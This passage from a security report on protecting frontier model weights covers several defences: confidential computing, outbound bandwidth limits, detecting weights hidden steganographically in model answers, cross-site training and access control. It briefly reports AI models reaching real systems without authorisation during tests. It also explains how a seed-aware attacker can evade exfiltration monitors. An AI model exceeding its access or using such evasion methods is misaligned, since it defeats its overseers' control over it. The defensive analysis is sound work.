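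These figures are probably out of date. Nvidia hadn't yet released drivers for this kind of protected training, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with programs that ran on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores. They checked the emulation against real protected hardware, but only on a single H100. In the GPT-2 XL runs, each GPU also processed only one example at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the communication.

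Nvidia's older Hopper chips had another option, Protected PCIe, which gave one tenant all eight GPUs in a server. Lee and colleagues note that this mode lost little performance because it left the links between GPUs unencrypted, on the assumption that nobody could tap them.

Blackwell chips encrypt those links in hardware. Support for protected jobs on several of them is recent: Nvidia's release notes for driver version 580 list protected mode for Blackwell only with single GPUs. Asad and Grunseid used version 595 to train models on eight B200s:

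| Model and arithmetic | Unprotected step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The 8-bit result may not be typical, because 8-bit arithmetic is supposed to be faster than 16-bit but was slower here even without protection.

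Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. Lower bandwidth can't fully explain the 8-bit result. In the earlier table, adding up values across GPUs takes about 19% longer with encryption, so even a job that did nothing else would slow down by less than 24%. Delays to small messages and commands probably account for some of the rest.

A 13% slowdown would make a 90-day training run take almost 12 days longer. To finish on time, a cluster of 20,000 accelerators would need about 2,600 more, assuming that speed grows in proportion to their number. A developer might accept this for its most valuable model, but probably not for every experiment.

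Protected mode also makes problems, such as a slow GPU, harder to diagnose. Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions in this mode because they could reveal protected data.

### Training across many servers

Asad and Grunseid's results cover one server, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. Protected mode on their system blocks direct RDMA transfers between a GPU's memory and a network card, so gradients sent over the network have to pass through one staging buffer as they leave the first GPU and another as they enter the next. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training.

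The earlier example, in which each network card sends 20 gigabytes in 0.4 seconds during a 20-second step, allows a rough estimate. At the speeds that Yin and Wang measured for a single program on a B300, copying the data out of one GPU takes 1.7 seconds and copying it into the next takes 1.8. If the three stages (copying out, sending and copying in) overlap perfectly, the exchange takes 1.8 seconds and lengthens the step by 7%. If they run one after another, it takes about 3.8 seconds and lengthens the step by 17%.

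Both figures assume that the accelerators are idle during the exchange and leave out the extra work of encrypting the data for the network. Better software could speed up the copies, since Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 gigabytes per second by running several processes at once. Configuration mistakes would add far more time. With the links between GPUs switched off, communication fell back to a path that carried only about 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, 20 gigabytes would take more than half an hour.

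Checkpoints pass through the staging buffer too, but much less often. Exporting 100 gigabytes from a GPU would take about 8 seconds instead of 2. Even if training stopped during the export, one checkpoint every half hour would add only 0.4% to training time. Reloading the model after a failure is a bigger concern. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 with standard software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that copied several parts in parallel.

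A new standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), is meant to let a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without going through staging buffers. If both the GPU and the network card support it, direct RDMA could work inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid's system didn't yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

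Nvidia says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. More of the communication could then use fast encrypted links instead of staging buffers. VentureBeat reports that each Rubin GPU has a link bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second, twice that of a Blackwell GPU, so the encryption hardware has to be twice as fast to keep the percentage loss from growing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises a version for developers of frontier models who rent whole servers, but a developer should test its own training job before relying on the advertised performance.

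### Attackers who can touch the hardware

Companies that sell confidential computing usually exclude at least some physical attacks from their promises. Nvidia's threat model includes an attacker who taps the connection between CPU and GPU, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe its memory or internal wiring. Gu and colleagues note that such an attack is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The exclusion is reasonable for most customers, but an SL5 attacker with a budget of $1 billion can afford to ruin many chips while learning to carry out the attack.

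The CPU is an easier target because its main memory usually sits in separate modules that plug into the motherboard. In 2025 several research teams inserted small, inexpensive circuit boards between the memory and the processor to record or redirect the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so repeated values revealed information about the contents. The teams broke enclaves from Intel and AMD, and some extracted the keys that sign attestation reports.

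A stolen attestation key is especially harmful because an attacker can use it to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the owner's key service may then release the keys that decrypt the weights. To get such a key, the attacker needs physical access to only one suitable machine, which need not be the one that will run the victim's job. Owners can reduce this risk by accepting attestation reports only from machines whose location and custody they have checked.

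Gu and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 on other flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. The flaws involve many different methods, and fixing them requires prompt firmware and microcode updates. They affect the GPU too, because the virtual machine holds the data before the GPU receives it and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

One of the main objections in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is that Blackwell relies on the CPU's enclave both to isolate GPU memory and to verify code. The draft calls for each accelerator to enforce its own isolation, even if an attacker controls the whole host. It also requires encryption on all links between accelerators that handle protected weights, and tamper protection for the chips.

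Confidential computing is most useful against remote intruders and administrators without physical access to the servers. It gives weaker protection against data-centre staff, whom a developer renting hardware may most want to exclude.

### Leaking data through permitted operations

An attacker may not need to break an enclave if the host can choose which operations the accelerator performs. For example, an accelerator must let programs copy data within its memory and export results. A compromised host could order it to copy part of the weights into the area reserved for results, then export them as if they were an answer. Checking the signature on each operation wouldn't help, because each one is legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest two approaches.

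The first is for the accelerator to check the whole sequence of operations. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that does this with modified firmware on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The prototype doesn't need a CPU enclave, because the host handles only encrypted data. When the host starts a job, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then compares the list of operations with a sequence that the model's owner has approved, and stops if the host has added, removed or reordered anything. It decrypts the weights only after this check. When the job finishes, it encrypts the results before giving the host access to them.

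In tests with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this generally slowed inference by less than 0.1%. A model with only 125 million parameters slowed more, by 0.9% with long inputs and 16% with very short ones. Loading that model took 50% to 71% longer, though it normally loads in a quarter of a second.

Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that the design would work for a frontier training run. Dhar and colleagues measured only inference. In training, accelerators would also have to exchange gradients without exposing them to the host. Their prototype blocks debugging tools, and they give only an informal security analysis. A developer that wants this design on another company's chips also needs that company's cooperation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop, so developers have to ask for them while the chips are still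 being designed.

The second approach is to give the host fewer operations to combine. A kernel here is a program that runs on an accelerator, and a fused kernel performs several operations as one unit. The developer would allow only fused kernels that reviewers have verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. The host could start an approved kernel but couldn't insert a copy command in the middle of it.

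Developers could begin this work without waiting for new chips. Fusing operations may save time in protected mode, because the CPU sends fewer commands. The main burden is on engineers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the approach to make software more complex, but they don't estimate how much work this would add. A stable inference service might need only a small set of kernels that rarely change. Researchers who try new model designs every day would need new kernels much more often, and each kernel would have to pass review before it could run on the protected weights.

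## Network cut-offs, outbound limits and training across several sites

Isolation, sandboxes and encryption are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. In case these defenses fail, a developer can also control the last step of a theft, when the copied weights have to leave the site. The size of a frontier model makes this step harder for the thief.

### Air gaps, diodes and outbound limits

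An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. Training data and software updates must still be brought in, and results taken out. People usually carry them on drives, so the drives and their handlers become the main way in and out. Engineers have to come to the site to fix faults, and patches arrive later than they would over a network.

An operator also has to keep checking that network cut-offs work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet.

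A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Most network software expects the receiver to confirm each delivery, which is impossible here, so the sender adds redundant data that lets the receiver detect or repair losses. Diodes can be fast. A 10-gigabit-per-second diode would carry a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at about 4 bytes of text per token, in about 13 hours.

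A data diode's protection depends on which way it points. If it points inwards, nothing can leave through that link, but malicious files can still enter and do damage. If it points outwards, for example to send logs to a monitoring centre, an outsider can't send commands through it, but stolen weights could leave with the logs. RAND's proposed inference facility relies on diodes.

An outbound limit keeps a two-way connection but caps how much data can leave per second. Researchers can still send commands and read answers, and incoming data can travel much faster than outgoing data. An intruder might change a firewall setting, so the cap should be in hardware that nobody can reconfigure from inside the cluster, such as an old network port that can't transmit faster than 10 megabits per second.

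| Restriction | What can cross | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Whatever people carry | Theft and attack over a network | Drives, their handlers and forgotten connections |
| Diode pointing in | Incoming data | Theft through that link | Malicious files can enter |
| Diode pointing out | Outgoing data | Remote control through that link | Weights can leave |
| Outbound limit | Data in both directions, but slowly outwards | Fast theft of large files | Small secrets and patient thieves |

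All of these measures fail if data can leave the cluster by another route. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes theft through the main network, through the management network and through covert channels. Storage can be another route because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, it may be used to share models with outside parties.

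The cap also has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second, enough to move 2 terabytes in 27 minutes.

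### How long a theft takes

Suppose a model has *N* weights, a thief stores each in *b* bits, and the outbound limit is *R* bits per second. Then:

time to copy the model = *N* × *b* / *R*

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. A thief may compress the weights to 4 bits each before sending them, as developers do to run models on cheaper hardware. This usually causes a modest loss of quality, which the thief may accept.

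| Outbound limit | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens per second |

The last column shows why outbound limits are attractive. At 10 megabits per second, more than 3,000 AI agents could each send 100 tokens per second continuously, while a thief using the whole link would still need days to copy the model. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, as they could an idea.

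Whether several days is long enough depends on how quickly the defenders notice. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored groups have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. Against such an attacker, a limit of 10 megabits per second doesn't prevent theft unless someone also watches the link. For a 4-bit copy to take a year, the limit would have to be about 127 kilobits per second. That would allow roughly 4,000 tokens per second, enough for 40 of those agents instead of 3,000.

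A slow theft has other disadvantages for the thief. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model may have lost its value by the time a leak lasting months or years is complete. During training, the weights also change at every step, so a copy made over 18 days would mix parts of many versions. Stealing a saved checkpoint avoids this problem, which is another reason to limit how many checkpoints a developer keeps and where it keeps them.

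### When legitimate data is as large as the weights

An outbound limit works only if the model weights are much larger than all the other data that has to leave the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption in the SL5 draft and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. They don't specify a limit because it depends on the size of the model and the strength of the attacker.

The table tests the assumption at 10 megabits per second. The checkpoint figures are for the trillion-weight model and assume a common optimiser that needs 14 bytes per weight in total. The figures for activations, a model's internal values as it processes text, are for a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte values per layer for each token.

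| Data | Size | Time to leave at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 130 days |
| Activations for one million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 30 days |
| Customer answers totalling 10 trillion tokens | 40 terabytes | 370 days |
| Weights of a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | 3.3 hours |
| A 100-megabyte collection of source code | 0.1 gigabytes | 80 seconds |

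Checkpoints are fairly easy to deal with. The training run needs them nearby to restart quickly, so the developer can store them inside the protected zone. A remote backup would have to travel on an encrypted drive.

Activations are harder to fit within an outbound limit because researchers who study them to understand how a model works may save far more data than the weights contain. The SL5 draft proposes running this research inside the weight enclave, its term for the isolated network zone where systems that handle protected weights operate. Researchers could export a chart or a summary instead of the raw values. This should work when they know what to look for, but exploratory work would be slower because every new analysis program has to enter the enclave first.

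The assumption fails when a cluster serves heavy customer traffic. A service that produced 10 trillion tokens a day would need an average of 3.7 gigabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the trillion-weight model in about 1.2 hours. A developer can set a low limit for training and internal research and serve customers from elsewhere, but the servers that handle customer requests also need a copy of the weights. The low limit then protects only unreleased models and the training state of released ones.

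For internal use, Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce outbound traffic. The system can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine many results into one, or send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out. The last option somewhat reduces research quality if the less capable models misinterpret the plan.

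Smaller models and better compression also make theft easier under an outbound limit. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model may keep much of the large one's value at a hundredth of its size. If a company has adapted a model whose original weights are public, a thief needs only the changes to those weights, which may compress much further than a complete model. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest item worth stealing, though no practical limit is low enough to protect source code.

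### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An intruder on the server can hide stolen data in a language model's legitimate answers. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one using random numbers. The intruder can influence that choice to encode data. For example, if "big" and "large" are about equally likely, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account collects the bits. Hiding a message in innocent data is called steganography.

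Filters for strange-looking text don't help much, since a good steganographic answer looks like any other. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the token choices instead. The random numbers used to choose tokens are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted server can replay the same prompt with the same seed and work out which tokens the first server should have picked. Because the trusted server already has the finished answer, it can process all of it at once, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it.

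Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs, because tiny rounding differences between GPU calculations can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. An intruder can hide data in these differences, and Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much would go undetected. On a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for leaking data remained, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. In their example, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

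That figure depends on a usable alarm. The original scheme does not specify how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple version that raises an alarm at the first dangerous-looking token. In one type of attack, this alarm went off on nearly every stream of honest traffic and on none of the streams that contained stolen data. The attacker had used only very likely tokens, which the rule never classed as dangerous, while rounding errors in honest traffic sometimes produced an unlikely one.

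Their alternative gathers weak evidence over many answers. After each answer, the monitor updates a score:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ*, chosen using only earlier answers, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Over time, the score rises only if suspicious answers keep coming more often than they would if the answers were honest.

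The monitor runs seven such scores, which differ in how clear a mismatch must be to count, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. For honest traffic, the scores aren't expected to grow, so the chance that their average ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* raises this limit to 1%. The limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used in calibration, so an ordinary software update may require a new calibration.

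Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The first attacker didn't know the random seed, and the monitor caught it in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms. The second attacker, which knew the seed and changed a token only when honest rounding could plausibly have done the same, was much harder to catch. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, but on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

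At 0.030 bits per token, leaking the trillion-weight model would take about 530 trillion tokens. Sending them through a link limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than 50 years. If the intruder controlled all the servers of the service that generates 10 trillion tokens a day, the leak would take only 53 days, or 13 for a 4-bit copy. A leak on that scale would involve far more than 250 answers, so the monitor would have more time to detect it. Detection would still be uncertain, because an attacker who stays within the normal rate of mismatches adds no evidence for the monitor to accumulate.

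Output checks are useful against the theft of whole models but can't replace careful control of keys. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and might decrypt a checkpoint that the attacker had already copied. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more machine to protect.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

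Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block a suspected theft when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In the accompanying report, Anthropic described the controls as more experimental than the rest of its programme, which mostly followed established practice. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's systems.

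Setting a limit also had an immediate benefit. Anthropic first had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is a good reason to start with a generous limit. Even a limit too high to stop a theft requires engineers to list the legitimate data flows, which they need to do before they can lower it safely.

Anthropic's later claims about its outbound limits are modest. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but did not say they prevent it. It also said its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or attackers with a nation-state's capabilities. The August edition still listed the limits, according to a security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's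 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions. The secrecy is understandable, because knowing the exact limit would help a thief.

Anthropic's view of full isolation changed during 2026. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, includes a February plan for a small simulated research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes are evidence that Anthropic takes the option seriously, but little of the effort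 went into physical security to match, and the company hasn't said how much the isolation reduced productivity.

It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its production systems come from a particular set of weights. The prototype is meant to detect a tampered or substituted model rather than hidden data, but both kinds of check require a trustworthy record of what the servers produced.

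### Training in several places

Training runs are usually spread over several sites because one location may not have enough electricity for all the accelerators. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated optical network between its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training jobs. Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which hardly matters in a training step that takes 10 seconds.

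The main difficulty is the volume of data. If the trillion-weight model trains at two sites with 10-second steps, each site has to send 2 terabytes of gradients to the other at every step, or 1.6 terabits per second. An outbound limit of 10 megabits per second is 160,000 times too low.

Sites can exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then send each other only the overall change in their weights, combine the changes and continue from the result. A small language model trained this way across eight groups, with 500 times less communication, was as good as one trained with the ordinary synchronous method. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. Google research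 in 2025 found that any loss of quality from splitting the training shrank as models grew, though the models tested had a few billion parameters, not a trillion.

These results make training over ordinary long-distance links plausible. They don't make it compatible with a strict outbound limit:

| Exchange of a 2-terabyte update | Average outgoing rate | Multiple of a 10-megabit limit | Time to copy the weights at that rate |
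|---|---|---|---|
| Every step (10 seconds) | 1.6 terabits per second | 160,000 | 10 seconds |
| Every 500 steps (83 minutes) | 3.2 gigabits per second | 320 | 83 minutes |
| Once a day (8,640 steps) | 185 megabits per second | 18.5 | 1 day |
| Once every 18.5 days | 10 megabits per second | 1 | 18.5 days |

The last column matches the first because an uncompressed update is as large as the model. Any limit high enough for one update per day is also high enough for a thief to copy the whole model in a day. More generally, if an update has size *U* and the stolen copy has size *W*, then:

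shortest time to copy the model = time between updates × *W* / *U*

Compressing the updates therefore helps only if they shrink more than the stolen copy does. If both go from 16 bits per weight to 4, the theft takes exactly as long as before. To send one update per day under the 10-megabit limit, engineers would have to compress it to 108 gigabytes, less than one bit per weight. At 1% of the original size, a daily update would need less than 2 megabits per second, so the limit could be lower still. But engineers would have to show that a frontier model still learns well with such heavily compressed updates and 8,640 steps between them, 17 times the interval in the original DiLoCo result.

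The averages also make training across sites look easier than it is. A daily update sent slowly over 24 hours arrives a day late, so the receiving site has to combine it with weights that have since changed. If the site instead pauses training until the update arrives, it needs a much faster link for a short time, or its accelerators sit idle.

Legitimate updates are also sensitive. Someone who records and decrypts every exchange, and knows the starting weights and optimiser settings, can add up the changes to reconstruct the finished model. An outbound limit doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is outside the boundary and collects what the developer sends on purpose.

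### One building per enclave

The SL5 draft puts security ahead of training across several sites by requiring each weight enclave to stay within one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites, but they can't have a direct network connection, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The rest of the draft's protected network can extend over several sites, so researchers could work in a different city from the weights.

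Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative workaround, they suggest that sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to this than ordinary pretraining because much of its computing time goes into generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do alone.

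Moving data by drive provides plenty of bandwidth, since two terabytes fit on one drive and a six-hour journey is equivalent to a link of about 740 megabits per second. The delay is the bigger problem. If two sites train for 24 hours and then wait six for the delivery, their accelerators are idle for a fifth of the time. If they keep training while the drives are in transit, each update is 2,160 steps old on arrival. Sites an hour apart would lose much less, but they may share the power shortage that led the developer to split the run.

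Physical transfer also bypasses the outbound limit. A system that can write gradients to a drive can also write weights to it, and a pocket-sized drive can hold the whole model. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a drive in transit, but not if an insider has put unauthorized data on the drive and can decrypt it. The developer needs a separate system to check what is written to each drive, and should keep the encryption keys away from the people who transport the drives.

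The simplest solution for a developer that wants this level of protection is to build one site large enough for the whole run. The developer may then have to wait years for power or train a smaller model than its competitors. It can still use several sites without exchanging gradients between them if each site trains a different model or runs its own experiments.

### Encrypting a long-distance link

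Thiergart and colleagues list the main premise of their one-building rule as an open question. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they might relax the rule if evidence showed that it was possible. They already permit encrypted links between sites for the parts of the protected network outside the enclaves.

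Each of these links needs at least two inline encryptors in series, from different suppliers. An inline encryptor is a device at the edge of a site that encrypts everything leaving it. The second device encrypts the output of the first, and two matching devices at the other end remove the layers in reverse order. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's firmware or key management still has to break the other supplier's encryption. The draft takes this approach from the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

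Every encryptor must also meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only governments and their contractors can get them. For enclave traffic between nearby buildings, the draft requires physically protected cable routes in addition to encryption.

Doubling the encryptors costs little on a slow link but much more on a fast one, which needs more devices. Exchanging full gradients in every step at 1.6 terabits per second would fill 16 encryptors of 100 gigabits per second each, so two layers at both ends would take 64 devices. The encryptors should also be fail-closed, so that a broken one stops the traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. In synchronous training, one failure could then halt both sites until a spare takes over. The draft also leaves open how to provide such spares.

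Two suppliers give much less protection if their devices use the same algorithms, because one mathematical breakthrough could defeat both layers. The best-known threat of this kind is a large enough quantum computer, which could break the public-key methods that many devices use to agree on keys and check signatures. The newer American post-quantum standards are designed to withstand such attacks.

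An operator can ask its suppliers which algorithms each device uses to agree on keys, encrypt data and verify software updates, then move to the post-quantum standards wherever possible. The update mechanism is easy to forget, but an attacker who can forge a supplier's signature might install new firmware without breaking the encryption. Replacing the algorithms can take a while because a supplier may have to resubmit a changed device for testing.

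In the meantime, the two layers should at least rely on different mathematics. One could use a post-quantum method to agree on keys, and the other could use secret keys that staff carry to both sites. Carrying keys by hand is manageable for two data centres, though it would be impractical for a website with millions of visitors.

Waiting to switch to better encryption algorithms carries a risk even if nobody can break the link today, since an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it later. Switching later wouldn't protect traffic already recorded. With an update every 500 steps, a 90-day run sends about 3 petabytes in each direction, which a state could easily store. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so a recording may be worth little if it stays unreadable for ten years, but one that becomes readable within months could give the attacker a current model.

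## Access control for researchers, software and AI agents

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which person or program may perform which action on which data. It governs who inside a site may open a checkpoint or change the training code, whereas encryptors and outbound limits control what crosses the site's boundary.

### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually with a password, a hardware key or a certificate. Authorisation determines whether that user may perform the requested action. A cluster needs both, since an attacker with a stolen key can pass authentication.

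The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took weights or customer data. Holding the key was enough for authentication, but a stricter authorisation rule tying each key to particular models might have limited what the contractors could do with it.

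Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions that their work requires. Need-to-know applies the same idea to information, so even a trusted senior engineer doesn't see a training recipe without a current need for it. Temporary access expires after a set time, so a stolen credential is useful for hours instead of years. Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead.

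The value of two-person approval depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of working for the attacker. Then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With *p* = 1%, the results are:

| People with access | At least one works for the attacker | At least two do |
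|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Requiring two people helps a great deal in a group of ten and much less in a group of 200. This supports the experts in RAND's earlier study who wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The calculation assumes that honest approvers read what they approve, because if they approve everything, one dishonest person can defeat the rule.

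### A code change with open access

These rules make even ordinary tasks harder. Suppose a researcher changes how the training code adjusts the weights, runs the code, and then inspects a checkpoint to see what the change did.

With open access, a researcher logs in to the cluster, edits the code there and starts the job. When a checkpoint appears, they load it in an interactive session and plot whatever looks interesting. Each question takes perhaps a minute to answer. They can also copy the checkpoint to their own machine. Thiergart says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, though she expects developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

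This arrangement doesn't slow the researcher down, but it stops only attackers without an account. Someone who steals the researcher's credentials can copy the checkpoint as easily as the researcher can.

### The same change through a broker

A broker is a service between users and the cluster. It receives each request, checks it against a set of rules, carries it out with its own credentials and records it. Researchers therefore don't need accounts on the machines that hold the weights.

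The table compares a broker with the SL5 draft's weight enclave. The delays are estimates based on how each control works, not measurements.

| Step | Broker: time lost and attack stopped | Weight enclave: time lost and attack stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | Almost none; the researcher edits elsewhere, so an intruder can't alter files on the training nodes directly | Little for small experiments; the researcher edits outside the enclave, so a hijacked coding session can't read the weights |
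| Start the run | Seconds for an automatic check; stops jobs that request another project's data | Hours or days for testing and signing; stops unapproved code |
| Open the checkpoint | Minutes if access needs approval; stops browsing through unrelated checkpoints | A wait for a second person, plus signing for each new analysis program; stops an insider acting alone |
| Take out the result | Seconds to log the export; helps to detect theft but may not prevent it | Little for a chart, much more for raw data; an outbound limit slows bulk copying |

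A broker works best when most requests follow a pattern, because its rules can then approve a normal training job immediately and send an unusual one to a person. The logs should go to a system that neither the researcher nor the broker's ordinary administrators can edit, or an intruder may erase the evidence.

The main gap is that a broker usually can't determine whether an approved job will copy the weights into its output, even though it can check which program the job will run, which data it will read and how many accelerators it will use.

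### The same change in a weight enclave

Weight enclaves are meant to narrow that gap by controlling which code can run. Thiergart and colleagues require enclave machines to run only programs on an approved list. Each program must pass testing rigorous enough for the threat of an attack by a state, and then receive a cryptographic signature.

A signing service approves a program by computing a fingerprint of it and signing that fingerprint with a secret key. Before running the program, the enclave machine computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the program since approval. This stops an intruder from installing a new tool or altering an approved one. It doesn't stop a harmful program that the testers missed, and anyone who steals the signing key can approve any program.

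The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave because an interactive session runs whatever the user types, which would bypass human review. Researchers can still experiment quickly in the wider protected network, where code can run without full human review. In the example, the researcher would first try the change there on a smaller, less sensitive model before submitting it for use on the protected one.

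Requiring signed programs slows inspection of the checkpoint most. Suppose testing and signing an analysis program takes four working hours. A researcher with 20 questions, each depending on the last answer, would need 80 hours instead of 20 minutes. If they could group the questions into four programs, they would need 16 hours. A library of signed tools for common questions would reduce the wait further, but wouldn't help much with questions nobody had anticipated.

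The draft also requires two people to approve operations on the weights, including at least one custodian from its highest personnel tier. To enforce this, it allows either approval software that waits for both people or a cryptographic key split so that neither person can use it alone. Someone who takes over the approval software might be able to bypass the requirement.

Developers have to choose carefully which operations need approval from two people. Hardware failures may force a large run to reload a checkpoint several times an hour, so people can't approve every reload. It would be more practical for two people to approve a signed restart program that can load checkpoints into the same training job but can't send them anywhere else.

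### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists two-party authorisation, change-management rules and control over the software on employees' devices, alongside its outbound limits. These three controls cover several steps in the example, but with an important limitation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) distinguished basic insiders from sophisticated ones, whom it defined as employees who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders. If the term still had that meaning, the exclusion applied to the employees whose requests two-party authorisation is meant to check. The control may still have made theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them.

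Anthropic has since set a more ambitious goal for the industry, recommending that developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the blog thezvi. For access control, this means that nobody should be able to override the controls alone. Anthropic's safety roadmap also includes plans to keep records of critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats.

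Anthropic hasn't published how much its isolated research prototypes reduce productivity, so outsiders can't tell whether an enclave would slow research by 5% or by half. The slowdown probably differs between teams, since exploratory research needs far more new programs than a long training run does.

### Keeping ideas in compartments

Someone who is prevented from copying a checkpoint can still explain how the developer trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, including six they added specifically for insights. These six include watching someone's screen, drawing information out in conversation and learning from former employees.

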